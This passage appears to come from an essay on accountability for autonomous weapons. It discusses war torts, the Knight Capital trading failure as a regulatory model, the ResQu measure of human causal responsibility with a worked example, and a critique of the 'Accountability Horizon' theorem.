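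Learned software might make this defence harder to use. A fixed speed threshold is plainly a precise specification, but a government that approves a set of training images and an accuracy target may not have approved the rule that later caused a death. But contractors have another defence, based on the government's immunity for combat activities. In 1992 a federal appeals court used it to dismiss claims by the airliner victims' families against companies that had helped build the Vincennes's air-defence system.

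The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons can seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting wilfully, and that states should be liable for such "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Modern tort law grew partly because industrial machinery injured people whom nobody meant to harm, and she thought autonomous weapons created a similar need. In 2022 she proposed that states should pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war.

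War torts would deal with several of the problems described above. A victim would not have to prove intent or understand the software, and a state that has to pay for every error has a reason to prevent errors. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting, and a government that ignores the existing duty to pay compensation would probably ignore a new one. A family could also receive compensation without learning who made the decision. Crootof meant war torts to work alongside criminal law, and they would be a poor substitute for it.

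### Knight Capital

Financial regulators already penalise firms for failing to control automated systems, without proving that anyone intended harm. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers. The code reused an order marker, called a flag, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

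Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the program and had not retested Power Peg, so Power Peg kept sending orders. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the flag to activate Power Peg there too.

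This failure closely resembles the one at Dhahran, where programmers had also updated only part of a system. Knight was also warned before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC could hold Knight responsible without finding a person who intended the trades or could have predicted them, because its market access rule requires brokers to maintain controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of automated trading. Knight's controls were inadequate. The firm had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it, and no adequate written procedures for installing code. It paid a $12 million penalty. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year, and the SEC found Knight's certification defective.

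A similar rule for weapons could require a second person to check each software update, a launch limit that works separately from the main program, and a named officer who certifies both. Investigators could then ask whether that officer had done the job, even if nobody could explain the failure. A serious weakness of the comparison is that the SEC is independent of the firms it regulates, while usually only inspectors from an army's own government check its software.

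### Measuring a person's influence

Rules that put a person in charge do not show how much that person affects the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure it. Their formula for human causal responsibility is:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is what the whole system does, such as fire or hold fire, and *Y* is what the automation reports. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event that happens with probability *p*, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This equals 1 bit if the chances are even and 0 if the outcome is certain. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the system's action that remains once one knows the automation's report. Under the model's assumption that only the person can account for this remainder, the ratio gives the person's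 share.

Suppose a computer labels half of all objects "missile" and half "aircraft". The crew fires at 90 percent of the objects labelled "missile" and 10 percent of those labelled "aircraft".

1. Overall the crew fires half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit.
2. Once the label is known, the chance of firing is either 90 or 10 percent. Both give an uncertainty of 0.47 bits.
3. The crew's causal responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47 percent.

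The figure falls to 8 percent if the crew follows the label 99 percent of the time, and to zero if it always does, even though a person presses the button each time.

Douer and Meyer modelled an ideal operator who knows how reliable the automation is and combines its report with independent information. The operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent when the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the automation was more than three times as good. In the model, responsibility was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading.

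The operator's share rose if the operator and the designers weighed the possible mistakes very differently. With automation three times as good as the operator, it rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An operator who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians, for example, has a reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

The measure is useful for comparing designs before anyone uses them, but it is a poor guide to blame, because it describes what people do on average and not what they could and should have done on a particular occasion. A crew that ignored the label and decided by tossing a coin would score 100 percent. A safety driver who never looked at the road would score zero, although looking was her job. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes an ideal operator who knows the automation's weaknesses, but the Patriot crews' training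 before the 2003 war did not cover the misclassifications that Army tests had found.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which accountability becomes impossible once machines are autonomous enough. They imagine people and AI agents dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares, and set four conditions for a legitimate division:

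- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and machines influence each other in a loop. It assumes that this loop settles into a stable state, and that each machine's behaviour combines what its human supervisor would approve with a policy of its own. It also assumes that those who can affect an outcome are the same ones who can partly foresee it.

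Each machine has an autonomy score, Λ, which is the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy multiplied by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. The proof uses the lowest score in the loop and an outcome that only members of the loop can affect.

1. By attributability, only the *n* members of the smallest loop can receive shares.
2. Each can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ, according to a lemma proved earlier in the paper.
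3. By foreseeability, no share exceeds 1 − Λ, so the total is at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. By completeness, the total must be 1. This is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

For one officer and one machine, *n* is 2 and the limit is 0.5. If the machine scores 0.8 on both measures, Λ is 0.64. Each of the two can then bear at most 36 percent of the responsibility, which leaves at least 28 percent with nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the threshold on 3,000 simulated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

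The theorem does not cover most of the weapons discussed here. A drone that flies without a radio link has no feedback loop with its operators, and the theorem does not apply to one-way arrangements, however autonomous the machine is. It might apply to a command post where software proposes targets, officers accept or reject them, and the software adapts to their answers.

Even there, the conditions fit the law of war badly. The model lets machines receive shares, so a "complete" division could assign half the responsibility for a death to a computer, which the Geneva draft rules out. The foreseeability condition is also far too strict for accidents. If a commander knows that an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander, her share can be at most a thousandth. The shares of a handful of such people could not add up to 1, even if they were using rifles instead of autonomous weapons.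 Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1.

The second step of the proof also has a problem, because people can often foresee a common outcome without being able to predict the machine. If nine out of ten alerts at a command post end in a launch, an officer can expect a launch with 90 percent confidence while knowing nothing about the software's beliefs. In the example above, the lemma would limit that confidence to 36 percent. The paper's appendix includes the outcome's baseline probability in a related calculation, but the lemma leaves it out, so the proof does not establish the theorem in general.

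Courts do not usually need shares of responsibility that add up to 1. Two commanders can each be fully guilty of the same crime, and under joint and several liability a victim can recover the full loss from any one of those who caused it.
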